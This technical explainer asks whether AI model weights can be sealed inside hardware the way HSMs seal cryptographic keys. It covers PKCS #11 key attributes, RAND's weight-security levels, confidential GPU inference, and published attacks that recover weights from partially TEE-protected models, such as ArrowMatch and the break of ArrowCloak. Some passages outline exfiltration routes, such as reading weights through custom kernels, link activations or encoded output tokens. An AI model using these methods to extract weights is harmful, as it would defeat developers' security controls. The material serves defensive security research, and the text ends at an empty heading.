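# Can AI Model Weights Be Sealed in Hardware the Way HSMs Seal Cryptographic Keys?

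## How an HSM keeps a key, and what the same would mean for a model

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-protected device that holds cryptographic keys and uses them on request without releasing them. Certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites, keep their signing keys in HSMs. Banks use HSMs for card PINs, and cloud providers use them for the keys that encrypt customers' data. An intruder who takes over a server connected to an HSM may be able to sign things with the key during the intrusion, but cannot take the key and keep signing elsewhere.

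AI developers face a similar theft problem. A model's abilities are in its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's restrictions and monitoring. RAND (2024), the US research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimated cost of half a cent or less per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) to run such a model. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. Several people have therefore asked for hardware that would run a model but, like an HSM with its key, have no function for releasing the weights. Sealed weights, in this sense, exist unencrypted only inside the hardware that runs them.

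### Inside an HSM

Software usually communicates with an HSM through PKCS #11, a programming interface for HSMs and smart cards that the standards body OASIS maintains. OASIS (2023) made version 3.1 a full standard in July 2023, and OASIS (2026) opened a public review of version 3.2 that ran until 17 May 2026. The names below come from an earlier draft of version 3.2, *PKCS #11 Specification Version 3.2* (OASIS, 2025).

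Suppose a certificate authority needs a new signing key. Its software logs in to the HSM and calls a function named C_GenerateKeyPair. The HSM draws random numbers from its own generator, computes a public key and a private key, stores the private key, and returns the public key with a handle, which is only a reference number. The software passes the handle to the HSM whenever it needs to use the private key, but never has the private key itself.

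Each key has attributes, most of them true-or-false flags, that determine what the HSM will do with it. If CKA_SENSITIVE is true, the HSM won't reveal the key's secret value in plaintext. If CKA_EXTRACTABLE is false, the HSM won't reveal the value in plaintext or export the key in encrypted form. A key that is sensitive but extractable can therefore still leave the HSM encrypted. Software can set CKA_SENSITIVE to true and CKA_EXTRACTABLE to false, but it can't reverse either change. Other flags record the key's history. CKA_LOCAL is true only if the HSM generated the key itself or copied it from a key it had generated, and CKA_NEVER_EXTRACTABLE is true only if the key has never been extractable. An auditor can use these flags to distinguish a key generated inside the HSM from one imported from, say, a laptop, where a copy may remain.

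All this depends on somebody setting the flags correctly. OASIS leaves a symmetric key non-sensitive unless the caller specifies otherwise. The HSM maker Thales is stricter with private keys. According to its *Key Attribute Defaults*, private keys generated on its device are sensitive and non-extractable by default.

To sign a document, the software sends the HSM the handle and a digest of the document. In RSA, one of the older signature schemes, the private key is a number d, the public key is a pair of numbers n and e, and the HSM computes s = m^d mod n, where m is the padded digest. Anyone can then check the signature by confirming that s^e mod n equals m. The signature depends on d but doesn't help anyone find it, because someone with only the public key can pick a random s, compute m = s^e mod n, and get a pair that satisfies the same equation. As long as padded digests look random,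 genuine signatures look just like pairs made this way. Careless design or use can remove this protection. In ECDSA, another common signature scheme, signing two different documents with the same random number exposes the private key.

If the software, or an intruder using it, tries to read the private key with the general-purpose C_GetAttributeValue, the HSM returns an error. The other functions pose more of a risk. The HSM's interface is small compared with an operating system's, but the draft lists about a hundred functions, nine of which create, wrap, unwrap or derive keys. This makes composition attacks possible, in which an intruder combines permitted operations to release a secret. Several attributes are meant to block such combinations. One restricts a key so that only a wrapping key marked as trusted can encrypt it for export, and Thales' *PKCS#11 attributes* lists a wrapping permission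 that only the HSM's security officer can grant.

Somebody may also steal the HSM and open it. The relevant US standard, FIPS 140-3 from the standards institute NIST, sets four rising levels of security across eleven areas, including physical security. According to the consultancy Corsec's page *FIPS 140-3*, a device must show evidence of tampering at Level 2, and from Level 3 it must detect tampering and respond. In practice, an HSM of this grade surrounds its circuits with sensors, often a mesh of fine conductors, and if someone drills or opens the case, it overwrites its small key memory before the intruder can reach it.

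Six properties make the arrangement work, and each later comparison with a model comes back to one or more of them.

1. The secret is inside. The HSM generated the key, or at least holds the only plaintext copy.
2. The operation is inside too. Signing and decrypting happen next to the key, so no other machine ever needs it.
3. The interface is narrow: a fixed set of commands, none of which returns the key, and no way for a caller to load code of its own.
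4. Tampering destroys the secret before the attacker can read it.
5. Outputs reveal nothing about the key. Even the checksum that owners use to confirm that two devices hold the same symmetric key is only three bytes long, and OASIS specifies that it should be useless for recovering any part of the key.
6. Backup is controlled. A key that exists in one device dies with that device, so owners make copies, but in encrypted form and for other HSMs only.

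Engineering supplies most of these, but the fifth depends on mathematics, and better hardware cannot make up for missing mathematics. A language model's answers are useful because they carry information that training stored in the weights. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal a model therefore includes two that work from its outputs. Extraction recovers parameters from the answers, and distillation trains another model on them to reproduce the original's abilities.

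### The model's side of the comparison

Weights are the learned parameters of a neural network. RAND's definition includes the biases, which are constants the network adds at each step. The weights of the largest models take up terabytes.

Inference means running a trained model. The hardware multiplies the input by the weights, layer after layer, to produce each token. Ordinary arithmetic requires unencrypted numbers, so the hardware must have the weights in readable form for as long as the model is in service.

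An accelerator is the chip that does this arithmetic, usually a graphics processor (GPU). While the model runs, the weights sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacked beside the accelerator's cores.

The host is the ordinary server around the accelerators. Its processor and operating system load the model, pass requests in and collect the answers. Unless the host has special protection, an administrator can read whatever it handles.

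A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, intended to prevent even the operating system and the machine's owner from reading its contents. Confidential computing means running work in a TEE to protect data during processing as well as in storage. Irregular, an AI security company, describes confidential inference as an arrangement among a model owner, a user with sensitive data and a cloud provider, none of whom has to trust the others. Both the data and the weights are unencrypted inside the TEE, so their protection there depends on the hardware isolation.

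Attestation lets an outsider check that a machine's hardware protections are in place. The chip holds a private signing key that its manufacturer has certified. As the machine starts, the hardware records cryptographic fingerprints of the firmware and software it loads. When an outsider sends a fresh random number, the chip signs it together with the fingerprints. The outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the fingerprints against the expected ones, and only then sends any secrets. The scheme is no more secure than the chip's signing key, so the chip must do on a small scale what an HSM does and keep a key secret inside hardware.

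Key wrapping means encrypting one key with another so that the first can leave a device in unreadable form. The recipient needs the wrapping key to decrypt it, and owners normally keep the wrapping key inside HSMs at both ends.

### Two designs that share a name

A claim that an HSM protects a model's weights can refer to two different designs. In the one common today, the HSM holds only the key that encrypts the weight file, not the weights themselves. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), published by government agencies, advises operators to encrypt the weights in storage and keep the keys in an HSM for decryption on demand. This protects the weights if a disk is stolen or a backup goes astray. But the server has to decrypt the file to run the model, which leaves the weights readable in memory, outside the HSM's protection. Fortanix, which sells protection against this, warns that anyone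 with access to the host can then steal the model. The company has a commercial interest in the warning, but the exposure it describes follows from how inference works.

Fortanix closes part of the gap by joining the HSM to a TEE. The model's owner encrypts the weights, packages them as a virtual machine and ships them to a customer's own data centre. Software there checks an attestation that covers both the processor and the GPU. The HSM releases the decryption key into the TEE only if both match the expected state, and the model then decrypts and runs there. Fortanix describes the key as both non-exportable and released to the TEE, but strictly it cannot be both. Probably, as is usual, a non-exportable master key wraps a second key, and the HSM releases only the second key.

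The key that the HSM releases to the TEE is the weak point. An AES-256 key is 32 bytes long, short enough to copy out by hand, and anyone who has it and the encrypted file can decrypt the whole model. Once the key is released, the HSM no longer protects the weights, and their security depends on how well the TEE protects them, regardless of the HSM's certification.

The other design keeps the weights inside the hardware that runs the model, as an HSM keeps its key. That hardware computes with the weights and has no command that outputs them. Products can be told apart by what crosses the boundary of the protected device in normal use. If a key to the weights crosses it, the product belongs to the common design, however strong the HSM. A product may follow the HSM design if only prompts and tokens cross.

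### Who has asked for an HSM for weights

The idea has a short history. A commenter on an internet forum described an "HSM-analogue for ML", hardware that stores model weights in permanent memory, performs inference, and provides no way to get the weights back out. The commenter added that, if it withstood physical attack, companies could use it to run closed models on a customer's premises, and that there might be a market for this. RAND described the idea most fully in 2024, as part of a scheme of five security levels for model weights. The SL5 Task Force, whose SL5 Standard is named for the highest of those levels, has since taken up the idea.

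RAND built the levels from a list of attack routes and interviews with 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at AI companies. For each level, RAND names the attacker that a system should be able to stop and proposes measures that add to those of the levels below. The table gives the attackers and, from a much longer list, the measure closest to the weights.

| Level | Attacker the system should likely stop | What it adds for the weights |
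|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Encryption in storage and in transit, on a best-effort basis |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Stronger encryption, with all keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Staff reach the weights only through interfaces that make copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Confidential computing when available; hardware limits on how much data can leave |
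| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Either complete network isolation or HSM-like devices that hold the weights |

RAND recommends confidential computing from SL4 onward, under three conditions. The TEE must resist physical attack, which TEEs on GPUs did not do at the time. The weights must be encrypted with a key that is generated in the TEE and stored nowhere else. The TEE must run only signed code, specified and audited in advance, that decrypts the weights, runs inference and outputs nothing but the model's response. As of mid-2024, RAND judged the technology nascent and not production-ready, though feasible in the near term, and it included the words "when available" in the recommendation. It still included the measure because the experts overwhelmingly agreed on it. The only other point on which they agreed so strongly was the value of modern, well-built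 security foundations.

Part of that judgment is now out of date. Fortanix lists two generations of NVIDIA GPUs, Hopper and Blackwell, as supported hardware for confidential inference, and Irregular has published a white paper with the AI developer Anthropic on how to design such systems. (Irregular's chief executive also co-authored the RAND report, so the white paper and the report are not independent sources.) Confidential computing for GPUs is now on sale, but that does not show that the products meet RAND's conditions, the hardest of which is physical resistance.

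The HSM itself appears at SL5, where RAND offers a choice between storing weights on a completely isolated network and in what it calls "HSM variants for ML". It expected all production use, public or internal, to run on the latter. The weights themselves, and not just their decryption keys, would exist only inside the TEE, and the device would support only inference and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). At SL4 signed code is enough to enforce the limits, but at SL5 they would have to be in the hardware. This matters because signed code can have bugs, and insiders can get bad code past a reviewer. Even a function that looks harmless can leak the model, and RAND gives the example of one that returns a single weight by its index, which a caller can run repeatedly until they have every weight. Fine-tuning is also risky because an engineer who can choose any loss function (the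 measure of error that training tries to reduce) can use it to read the weights, so RAND wanted the device to restrict that choice.

RAND wanted all this inside a tamper-proof enclosure conforming to "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6". That level does not exist, since the NIST standard has only four. RAND presumably meant the strictest level available. It acknowledged that even meeting the standard might not be enough and advised developers to consult national security agencies.

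The case for the device rests mainly on precedent. RAND pointed to the private keys of root certificate authorities, which are extremely sensitive but must be used to provide services at scale. It argued that an HSM-like approach is far more robust than its other measures because it shrinks the attack surface, leaves no person or group with free access to the weights, and depends less on staff configuring everything correctly. The approach would not stop anyone from misusing the model through its legitimate interface. The precedent is good for secrecy but weaker for scale, because a root authority typically keeps its key offline and rarely signs with it, leaving the daily volume to subordinate keys, whereas a commercial model needs all of its capacity online all the time.

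As far as RAND knew when it wrote, nobody had built the device. It considered SL5 as a whole unachievable at the time and thought it would probably require help from the national security community. The experts also disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought that SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others that no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND wrote that it had left out measures of unknown feasibility, yet it left several questions about this one open. It did not know whether the devices should be able to copy weights to one another so that a service can grow quickly, how accelerators would keep their weights synchronized during training, or how to prevent an attacker from reconstructing weights from gradients (the corrections that training computes) and inference results. An ordinary HSM can work alone, but RAND expected that these devices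 would be needed in large numbers and would have to communicate efficiently with each other.

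## Why a model does not fit where a key does

An HSM can hold a key partly because the key is tiny. A private key for P-256, a widely used elliptic curve for signatures, is 32 bytes. Developers of closed models rarely publish model sizes, so the best comparison is an open model, Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral released in October 2026. It has 1.05 trillion parameters, according to Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas para rivalizar com EUA* (2026), citing Mistral's technical documentation. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.05 TB, about 33 billion times the size of the key.

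Lower precision shrinks the file. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* gives about 610 GB for a version at four bits per parameter and 233 GB for a one-bit version from the outside developer Unsloth. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the heavier compression reduces quality. Even the 233 GB file is seven billion times the size of the key.

### What one token costs

The size of the weights matters more because they can't stay in storage most of the time. A model uses its weights again for every token, whereas signing uses the key for one short calculation.

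Large 4 is a mixture of experts, a network with many parallel blocks of weights, of which each token passes through only a few. Exame gives 49 billion active parameters per token, and Lautier gives 52 billion. With the lower figure at one byte each, the hardware reads 49 GB of weights to produce one token. If a single user is to receive 100 tokens a second, with nobody sharing the machine, the memory has to deliver:

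49 GB per token × 100 tokens per second = 4.9 TB per second

A top-end HSM performs 22,000 P-256 operations a second, according to Thales' *Luna Network HSM 7* data sheet (July 2026). If it fetched the key for each operation, it would read about 0.7 MB a second, seven million times less.

The weights cannot be stored in a sealed vault and sent to the accelerators as needed, because the transfer would be too slow. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a speed of about 10 GB a second for the encrypted link between a server's processor and an NVIDIA B200, a current data-centre GPU. Even with eight GPUs, each with its own link, fetching the 49 GB needed for each token would take 0.6 seconds. The weights therefore have to stay in the HBM beside the cores, and any sealing has to happen there too.

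Batching requests from many users reduces how much the GPU reads per token, because it reads a block of weights once and applies it to one token from each request. If every token used every weight, a batch of 128 would cut the reading per token by a factor of 128. The reduction is smaller for a mixture of experts, because different tokens go through different experts. At worst, a batch of 128 tokens uses all of Large 4's weights, so the GPU reads 1.05 TB, or 8.2 GB per token, a sixth of the unbatched figure. With 1,024 requests, the worst case would be about 1 GB per token.

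Asad and Grunseid measured the effect of handling many requests at once on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs serving MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active for each token. With confidential computing off, the server produced 173 tokens a second when it handled one request at a time. With 128 requests at once, it produced 6,042 tokens a second in total, about 35 times as many, while each user's share fell to about 47.

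Batching also takes up memory, because the GPU keeps a KV cache for each conversation. This is a store of intermediate results that saves it from reprocessing the whole text at every token. At one byte per weight, Large 4's weights take up 1,050 GB, so they need at least six B200s, which have 183 GB of usable memory each. Six would leave only about 48 GB in total for every user's cache and everything else. Mistral Medium 3.5 has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its 134 GB of weights fit on one B200 but leave little room for the cache, and vLLM's guide to serving the model, *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*, suggests using four. For Large 4 at one byte per weight, a server with eight B200s is a more realistic minimum.

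### An HSM beside an accelerator server

| | Luna Network HSM 7, fastest model | Server with eight B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Up to 64 MB | About 1,460 GB |
| Work per second | 22,000 P-256 operations | 6,042 tokens (MiniMax-M2.7, 128 requests) |
| Power | 84 W typical, 100 W maximum | Roughly 4.6 to 5.8 kW for the GPUs alone |
| Energy per operation | About 0.004 J | Roughly 0.8 to 1 J |
| Code it runs | Thales' firmware, plus optional customer modules | Whatever programs the serving software supplies |

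The GPU power figures are scaled up from Asad and Grunseid's readings of 577 to 728 W on a single B200 serving a different model, so the energy per token is only a rough estimate. The two machines differ most in memory. Storing Large 4 at one byte per parameter would take more than 16,000 of these HSMs, which together would draw about 1.4 MW and still could not run the model.

The two are much closer in operations per second, and with small models the server can even be faster. The cloud provider Vultr reports about 124,000 tokens a second from an eight-B200 server running eight separate copies of a model.

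For a sealed accelerator, the cost per operation probably matters more than the purchase price. Mistral charges $2.10 per million output tokens for Large 4, so hardware that made each token several times more expensive would suit only customers who value secrecy very highly. A certificate authority that signs a modest number of valuable certificates can afford to spend far more on protecting each signature.

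### The secret spreads over many chips

Once the weights occupy six or eight chips, the protected boundary has to include all of the chips and the wiring between them. In tensor parallelism, a common way to divide a large model, each GPU holds a slice of every layer and computes its part of the result. The GPUs then add their parts together over NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs, before the next layer starts. These intermediate results, called activations, cross the links, while the weights stay on their GPUs.

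Activations need protection too, because they can reveal the weights as well as users' data. The central step in a layer multiplies an input vector x by a weight matrix W to give y = Wx. Suppose an eavesdropper records as many independent inputs as W has columns, along with the matching outputs, and arranges them as the columns of two matrices X and Y. The eavesdropper can then calculate the weights exactly as W = YX⁻¹. Real link traffic often includes only the inputs or only the outputs, and nonlinear steps come in between, so recovering the weights would take more work. But readable links could still expose the weights even if the weights themselves never cross them.

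NVIDIA's confidential mode therefore encrypts NVLink as well as the connection to the host's processor and the channel that carries commands to the GPU. Larger installations are harder to protect. Egan's *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads* (August 2025) listed attestation, key management, secure interconnects and memory protection as areas where clusters of accelerators still needed work from security experts. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which they describe as structurally harder under confidential computing.

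### The chips have to be programmable

An application sends an HSM a named command such as "sign this digest", whereas serving software sends a GPU small programs, called kernels, that read numbers from memory, do arithmetic and write the results back. Asad and Grunseid's test, which imitates a model with 36 layers, launched about 181 kernels per step, where each step generates one new token for every request in the batch. They estimated about 185 launches per step in a real run on vLLM. Serving software can save time by bundling the launches and replaying them together, but the bundle still contains whatever kernels the software put in it.

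A programmable accelerator lacks the narrow interface of an HSM because the caller can write any function to run on it, including the one RAND warned about, which returns a weight given its index. A kernel that multiplies the weights by a prompt and a kernel that copies the weights into the output buffer both read the same memory and write to the same place, and nothing in a general-purpose GPU distinguishes the permitted kernel from the one used to steal the weights.

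Debugging tools widen the interface further. In confidential mode, NVIDIA disables kernel tracing in its profiler so that it can't leak protected memory, and restricts fine-grained GPU timers because their readings could also reveal information. An HSM's designer never has to give outside programmers either tool.

HSMs can have this problem too. Thales sells Functionality Modules, which let customers run their own code inside the secure part of the HSM. A customer who uses one has to vouch for that code. But an HSM, unlike a GPU, can do its ordinary job without any customer code.

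### Much more has to be trusted

If the hardware will run any kernel, protecting the weights depends on the software that chooses the kernels. That software is then part of the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold.

An HSM's trusted computing base is small and changes slowly. Thales (2025) publishes a security target, the document that defines what evaluators check, for the cryptographic module inside its network HSM. The evaluation follows Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, and covers named firmware versions. A December 2021 revision, for example, added versions 7.7.1 and 7.7.2. Thales does not give the firmware's size in its data sheet, but it writes the firmware for a fixed set of cryptographic tasks, and independent laboratories can examine each version.

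The confidential server that Asad and Grunseid tested needs much more software. Its protected virtual machine relies on Intel's isolation module, boot firmware, an operating system, NVIDIA's driver and firmware, the libraries and compilers that produce the kernels, and a serving program such as vLLM or SGLang. OpenSSL, a general cryptography library, encrypts the traffic to the GPU through an NVIDIA component that uses PKCS #11, the same interface HSMs use. The Linux kernel alone has tens of millions of lines of code, though any one build uses only a fraction of them. In most of these components, a serious bug could expose the weights while the attestation still looked correct, because attestation confirms which software loaded, not whether it has bugs.

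The software also changes quickly. According to vLLM's instructions, users had to install a nightly build, an automatic daily snapshot of the code, to run Mistral Medium 3.5 because no stable release supported the model yet. Asad and Grunseid used two versions of vLLM and needed a modified branch of SGLang to recover lost speed. If laboratories certified this software the way they certify HSM firmware, the certified version would be out of date within weeks.

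The base could be smaller. One model with a fixed architecture uses a limited set of kernels, so its owner could compile them once, have them audited, and build a device that accepts only those. RAND's proposal for SL5 goes further and puts the restriction in hardware. Restricting the kernels looks like the most promising way to shrink the base, but it gives up much of the flexibility that makes GPUs attractive. Each new architecture would need another audit or even another chip, and a developer that falls behind competitors on speed or features may not accept that for long.

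### The heat has to get out

A tamper-responsive enclosure works best when it surrounds the secret on every side. That is manageable for a network HSM that gives off at most 100 W and fits in one slot of a server rack. Eight B200s under load give off around 5 kW, not counting the processors, memory and fans. Air or liquid has to carry that heat away, and every vent or pipe through a tamper mesh is an opening that the designer must defend.

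The difficulty is one of engineering, not principle. A designer could seal each accelerator separately and conduct its heat through the enclosure wall to a cold plate outside, which would keep coolant out of the protected space. But the links between chips would then run outside the enclosures, protected only by encryption. A single enclosure around the whole server would protect the links too, but several kilowatts of heat would have to escape through its walls.

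### Whether size protects the weights

The size of a model's weights gives little protection against theft over an ordinary network connection, although a terabyte takes longer to move than a 32-byte key and the transfer is easier to notice. Large 4's 1.05 TB would cross a 10-gigabit link, the kind fitted to the fastest Luna HSM, in 14 minutes, and a 1-gigabit link in under two and a half hours. The four-bit version takes only 81 minutes on the slower link. Mistral lets anyone download the weights, so moving files of this size is already routine. Running the stolen model takes more equipment than copying it, since Mistral asks for four B200s or similar GPUs even for the four-bit version.

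A model's size gives no protection if the thief already has the encrypted file and needs only the key. Splitting the model across chips helps a little against physical theft, because someone who opens one of eight chips gets only about an eighth of the weights. But the chips are identical, so a method that works on one should work on the other seven.

The argument is much stronger if the weights can leave only through a slow channel, which is why limits on outgoing data are worth having. Suppose an attacker can encode weights in the text that the MiniMax server above sends out. With a vocabulary of 131,072 possible tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, so 6,042 tokens a second carry at most about 12.8 kB. Sending 1.05 TB at that rate would take 2.6 years, while a 32-byte key would take 16 tokens, or less than a tenth of a second even at the unbatched speed. The model's size is therefore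 a real obstacle when the interface is narrow, but less of one at scale, since an attacker who controlled a thousand such servers could send the whole model in about a day.

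## Sealing only part of the model

Most of a language model's parameters are in large matrices, and most of its computation is multiplying by them. The nonlinear steps, such as activation functions, take little computation and have few parameters. Researchers have therefore tried splitting the model so that a TEE on the CPU holds a small secret and does the nonlinear steps, while an unprotected GPU does the multiplications. If this worked, the part to seal would shrink from a terabyte to much closer to the size of a key.

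The alternative is to run the whole model in the processor's TEE, but *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong et al., 2023) cites a slowdown of about 50 times for this. GPUs with their own TEE avoid most of this slowdown, but phones and most PCs don't have such GPUs.

### Masking the inputs

Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh published Slalom, an influential early design, in 2019. Suppose the GPU has to multiply an input matrix X by a weight matrix W.

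1. Before the request arrives, the TEE picks a random matrix R, computes RW and stores both.
2. When X arrives, the TEE sends X + R to the GPU.
3. The GPU returns (X + R)W, which equals XW + RW.
4. The TEE subtracts RW to get XW, does the nonlinear step itself, and starts the next layer with a fresh mask.

With whole-number arithmetic modulo a large prime, X + R looks completely random and reveals nothing about X to the GPU. The model's numbers must be rounded to fit this arithmetic, which reduces accuracy somewhat. The TEE can also detect wrong answers from the GPU. It picks a random vector s, computes Ws in advance, and checks that the returned product Y satisfies Ys = X(Ws), which takes far less work than repeating the multiplication.

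The saving is smaller than it looks, because computing RW takes as much arithmetic as computing XW. If the TEE prepares its own masks, it does as many multiplications as before, only earlier. That may suit a phone that is idle overnight, but not a commercial server that is always busy.

A more basic problem with using Slalom to seal weights is that the GPU holds W in readable form. Zhang and colleagues left Slalom out of their tests because it does not defend against model theft. Some newer designs also leave the weights readable. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) replaces Slalom's masks with calibrated random noise, which avoids the rounding. On language models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, its system ran nearly twice as fast as inference entirely inside a TEE. It protects the user's prompt from the company running the model, but it puts model stealing out of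 scope because that company already has the weights. A buyer who wants sealed weights should therefore check what a "private inference" system protects and from whom.

### Disguising the weights

Masking W the same way, by giving the GPU W + R, would save the TEE no work. The GPU would return XW + XR, and the TEE would have to subtract XR. XR depends on the live input, so the TEE can't compute it in advance, and computing it takes as much work as computing XW. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as secure but self-defeating.

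Designers have instead used disguises with less overhead. Suppose W has two columns, a and b. The TEE gives the GPU 5b and 2a, the GPU multiplies the input by each, and the TEE divides the results by 5 and 2 and swaps them back. Zhou and colleagues found that seven published schemes used only four such operations, alone or in combination.

| Disguise | What the TEE does to the weights | How it corrects the GPU's result | What a thief can still see |
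|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Shuffles the columns | Puts the results back in order | Every column, in the wrong order |
| Scaling | Multiplies each column by a secret number | Divides by the same numbers | Every column's direction |
| Sparse mask | Adds secret values to a few entries | Subtracts the effect of those entries | Almost all the entries |
| Low-rank mask | Adds to all columns combinations of a few secret vectors | Does two small multiplications | Everything outside the space those vectors span |

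Other schemes keep selected layers or weights in the TEE and leave the rest on the GPU, in the hope that the exposed part is of little use by itself.

### How much the exposed part gives away

Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of scheme. They sorted ten published designs into five types, built one example of each, and attacked it as the owner of the device could. The attacker reads everything outside the TEE, downloads a public model with a similar structure, and copies the exposed weights into it. The attacker then trains this copy on the protected model's answers to a set of queries less than 1% the size of the protected model's training set.

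The tests covered three image classifiers on four datasets. The table compares the accuracy of the stolen copy with that of a copy made when the whole model was inside the TEE. The last column shows how much of the model's arithmetic the TEE would have to do to reduce the stolen copy's accuracy to that baseline.

| Design | What the TEE protects | Accuracy of the stolen copy, relative to full protection | Arithmetic needed in the TEE to match full protection |
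|---|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ | Last layer | 3.92 times | 82% |
| Serdab | First four layers | 4.03 times | 95% |
| Magnitude | Largest 1% of weights | 3.91 times | 91% |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers, with the rest scaled | 3.76 times | 95% |
| ShadowNet | Nonlinear steps, with the rest disguised | 4.28 times | Not adjustable |
| No protection | Nothing | 4.28 times | |

A thief's copy of ResNet18, one of the classifiers, was 15% accurate on a dataset of 100 image categories when the model was fully protected, 82% when it was unprotected, and between 70% and 79% under the five designs. Zhang and colleagues also recovered 95% of the weights that ShadowNet had disguised. The models were small by current standards, but the problem shown in the last column of the table applies at any scale, because sealing part of a model saves very little if the TEE has to do more than 80% of the arithmetic.

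The TEESlice paper attributes the leak to dividing the model after training. In all these schemes, the owner first trains the model on private data, which spreads private information through all the weights. TEESlice divides the model before this training. A public model goes on the GPU and never changes. The owner trains small additional slices on the private data, and these stay in the TEE, which masks whatever it sends to the GPU, as Slalom does. The TEE did about 5% of the arithmetic on average, and stolen copies were 1.23 times as accurate as under full protection. On a desktop PC, TEESlice ran 6 to 47 times faster than the whole model in the TEE, while an unprotected GPU ran 37 to 76 times faster.

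TEESlice is the most convincing of these designs because the weights on the GPU aren't secret, but that also means it can't help a developer whose whole model is secret. Somebody who adapts an open model for medical records could use it. The developer of a closed frontier model has no public backbone of similar quality to put on the GPU, and using its own base model would expose most of what it wants to protect.

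### Why a public base model helps the thief

Many companies fine-tune an open model instead of training one from scratch, and fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little. Anyone can download the same base model, so a thief starts with an approximate copy of every column. *TEESlice* (2024), a later paper on the same design, therefore assumes an attacker who has public pretrained models.

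The approximate copy is enough to undo shuffling and scaling. In BERT-base, an older language model that these experiments often use, many of the columns contain 768 numbers. The cosine similarity of two columns is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, while a fine-tuned column and the public column it came from often have a similarity close to 1. The thief compares each disguised column with all the public ones, and the right match has a much higher similarity than the rest. Scaling doesn't prevent this, because multiplying a column by a number doesn't change its direction. Comparing the lengths of the two columns then gives a good estimate of the secret number.

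### Attacks and repairs since 2025

*Game of Arrows* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned this into an attack called ArrowMatch. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack worked against five widely adopted schemes. *Game of Arrows* also proposed a repair, ArrowCloak, which hides the columns' directions. Before shuffling the columns, ArrowCloak picks one secret vector v and replaces each column w with pw + qv, using different secret numbers p and q for each column. The TEE needs only one additional small product, Xv, to correct the GPU's result. Against ArrowCloak, ArrowMatch did little better than an attacker who couldn't see the weights.

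Liu and colleagues broke the repair within a year. ArrowCloak shifts every column along the same direction, v, so v is the strongest direction in the exposed matrix, and a standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds it. The attacker removes that direction from both the exposed and the public columns, matches them as before, and solves for each column's p and q. Across six combinations of model and task, the attack put at least 99.92% of the columns back in the right order. The rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs, and the attacker never had to query the protected model.

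Wang and colleagues had argued that undoing ArrowCloak was as hard as Learning with Errors, a problem on which many modern encryption schemes rely. Liu and colleagues found that the argument ran in the wrong direction. A proof that a scheme is as hard to break as a known hard problem must show that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve that problem. Wang and colleagues had instead rewritten ArrowCloak's equation to resemble Learning with Errors, which doesn't show that ArrowCloak is hard to undo, because easy problems can be rewritten that way too.

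Using more secret vectors makes the model harder to rebuild but gives the TEE more work. With 512 vectors on BERT-base, the rebuilt model agreed with the original on only 48% of inputs in a two-way sentiment test, about what guessing would give. For a 768-by-768 matrix, correcting for 512 vectors takes 2 × 512 / 768, or about 1.33, times as much arithmetic as the multiplication that the method is meant to spare the TEE.

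Zhou and colleagues showed that any combination of the four operations that needs little compute can be written as (W + S + L)DΠ, where S is a sparse mask, L a low-rank mask, D the scaling and Π the shuffle. Their attack on this general form produced model copies with an average accuracy of 90%, compared with 91% for a thief with the unprotected weights and 62.5% for one without access to them. The attack needs at least four differently disguised versions of the same matrix, which the TEE supplies by regularly changing its secret numbers, a precaution meant to improve security.

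The largest model in these tests had 1.54 billion parameters, while Large 4 has nearly 700 times as many, and each accuracy figure comes from a single run. But there is little reason to expect size to help the defender, because by Liu and colleagues' analysis, ArrowCloak's secret vector should become easier to find as matrices get wider.

Zhou and colleagues also proposed a stronger disguise that mixes rows and columns together. It reduced the copies' accuracy to 62%, the same as for a thief with no access, but they tested it only against their existing attack, not one adapted to the new disguise, and they don't claim it is secure. It is also slow. In their prototype, one layer of BERT-base took 903 milliseconds, of which the GPU was computing for only about 5, while the TEE's work and the transfers took up the rest. The prototype ran Python inside the TEE, so better engineering would speed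 it up, but the GPU's share of the time would have to be far larger for the method to be worth using.

Shortcuts in masking the data can also expose the weights. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes an attack on a system, similar to the published TransLinkGuard, that shuffles the weights and masks the data. Preparing a fresh mask for every use was impractical, so the system built its masks from a fixed set of noise vectors. The attack recovered the secret shuffles layer by layer, exposing all the weights.

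These attacks would be harder against a frontier model with no public base, since Liu and colleagues need the base to match the columns. But the first two stages of Zhou and colleagues' attack, which line up the disguised copies and strip out the low-rank mask, don't use the base. They would still give a thief the weights except for a shuffle, a scaling factor for each column and a few altered entries. If an older version of the model leaked, it could also serve as the base. Nobody has shown that these disguises are safe for a model trained from scratch, whereas an HSM never releases its key in a form that depends on an untested disguise. The disguises' record so far gives a developer little reason to rely on them for a frontier model.

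### Replacing the hardware with cryptography

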